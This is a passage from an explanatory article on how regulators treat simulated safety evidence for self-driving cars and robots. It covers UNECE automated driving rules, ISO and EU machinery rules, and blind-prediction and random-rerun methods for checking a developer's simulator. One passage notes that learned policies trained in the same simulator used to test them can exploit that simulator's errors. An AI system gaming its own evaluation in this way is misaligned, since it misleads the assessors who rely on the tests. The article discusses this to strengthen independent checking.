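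The forum approved two sets of rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and must combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads.

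Draft Regulation 185, one of the two texts, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The other text is a global technical regulation, which each country has to write into its own rules. A country can decline if it gives its reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency.

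According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the UN rules rely less on fixed pass-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe enough. A late amendment to the global regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

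Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a passage under which assessors check "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars (virtual, track, real-world)". Foretellix sells coverage-measurement software, so it has an interest in stressing this point. The passage allows track tests to fill gaps in simulated tests, and vice versa. But simulation is a poor substitute if the track tests are missing because nobody could validate the simulator in those conditions.

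The international motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules on automated driving but wants people to treat them as "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework rather than the definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

### What applies to robots now

ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot cells, has traditionally listed several ways to verify a cell, including inspection, practical tests, measurement, observation of the robot at work and review of design documents. Simulation fits most naturally under design review. For example, engineers can use a simulated clearance study to support a fence layout, then confirm the layout with a test run. For contact with people, the German accident insurers' guidance requires measurements on the physical robot, so engineers can use simulated forces to prepare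 for those measurements but not to replace them.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to keep technical documentation that includes the results of the calculations, tests and inspections they used to verify that a machine meets the safety requirements. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the documentation must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. The documentation can include simulated results, but the regulation has no counterpart to the simulation handbook, so a manufacturer could describe many simulated runs without showing how well the simulator predicts the robot's behavior.

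The regulation also requires an outside body to assess certain systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. It refers to systems with "self-evolving behaviour", so whether it covers a network that stops changing after training is open to dispute. A policy that only moves parts may not need this assessment if a conventional controller limits the arm's speed, which gives developers another reason to keep safety functions out of the policy.

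Standards for humanoids are further behind. In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively to stay upright. Sárosi found that published research on humanoid safety focuses more on physical safety than on standards. Simulation is especially useful for these robots because testing a realistic fall on hardware can wreck an expensive machine. But it is also harder to justify, because a simulator can miss a fall completely, as Digit's backward fall showed.

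### The case for wider acceptance, and against it

The main argument for accepting more simulated evidence is that some tests are too dangerous to run physically. NAFEMS makes this point about medical devices, since a model can predict how a device will behave in the body without risk to a patient. Similarly, a robot developer can't ask a worker to trip beside a moving arm. Simulation can also reduce the number of physical tests by identifying the worst cases first, a use that NAFEMS describes as already established in industry. And an assessor who doubts a simulated result can rerun the simulation exactly, including its random numbers, which is impossible with a physical trial.

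These are good reasons to run simulations, but they don't show that the results are accurate. More dangerous situations usually provide fewer measurements to check the simulator against, and a simulator with the wrong friction coefficient gives the same wrong answer on every exact rerun.

Critics can also point out that the developer usually builds or configures the simulator, chooses the validation tests and sets the tolerance, and may keep the details secret for commercial reasons. ESRD, a company that makes engineering simulation software, argues in *Trustworthiness in Simulation* that existing standards focus on whether a company carried out the right activities. A model can comply with the ASME and NASA standards and still lack an error estimate for the quantity that matters. ESRD has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but its criticism partly applies to the EU driving rules.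 These require manufacturers to quantify uncertainty but let them decide how much is acceptable.

Tuning a system to the simulator that tests it is a more serious problem for learned robots than for blood pumps. A pump changes in response to simulation only when engineers redesign it, whereas a policy may train for millions of episodes in the same simulator that is later used to test it. The EU's credibility rules don't require manufacturers to disclose whether they also trained the driving system in the simulator. A robot standard should require this, because validating a simulator on ordinary behavior can miss the simulator errors that policies learn to exploit.

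### Checking a developer's simulator independently

A blind prediction prevents a developer from adjusting the simulator after seeing the test results. Suppose an assessor chooses 20 physical tests that the developer has never run, such as impacts on a force-measuring device with the arm in different postures. For each test, the developer submits a range that should contain the measured force 90 percent of the time. The assessor carries out the tests only after receiving these ranges.

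If the ranges are right and the errors are independent, about 18 of the 20 measurements should fall inside them. The chance that 15 or fewer will is only about 4 percent, so that result would be good evidence that the developer is overconfident. The assessor also needs to limit the width of the ranges, since a prediction of "0 to 1,000 newtons" would almost always be right. The developer can keep its source code secret. But the method works only for tests that someone can safely perform, so applying results from a measuring device to a worker's head still requires separate evidence.

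The assessor withholds the test scenarios until the developer has frozen the software, so that the developer can't tune the policy to them. If the policy fails and the developer retrains it, the next test needs new scenarios, because the developer now knows the old ones.

Current driving rules allow some independent checking but don't guarantee it. Under the EU regulation, the authority "may carry out physical tests of the complete integrated tool". GlobalAutoRegs lists two April 2026 proposals for the UN rules. The engineering association SAE proposed that an assessor's own tests should verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's testing, and the European Commission proposed allowing assessors to run these tests virtually, within the scope of the tools. Assessors who use the manufacturer's own simulator can catch a misreported result but not an error in the simulator.

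An assessor can catch such errors by repeating a random sample of the simulated passes on the robot. In the rover experiment described earlier, 47 percent of the simulated passes failed physically, so ten reruns would have had a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1 percent of simulated passes fail on the robot, ten reruns have about a 10 percent chance of finding one, and a 95 percent chance requires about 300 reruns.
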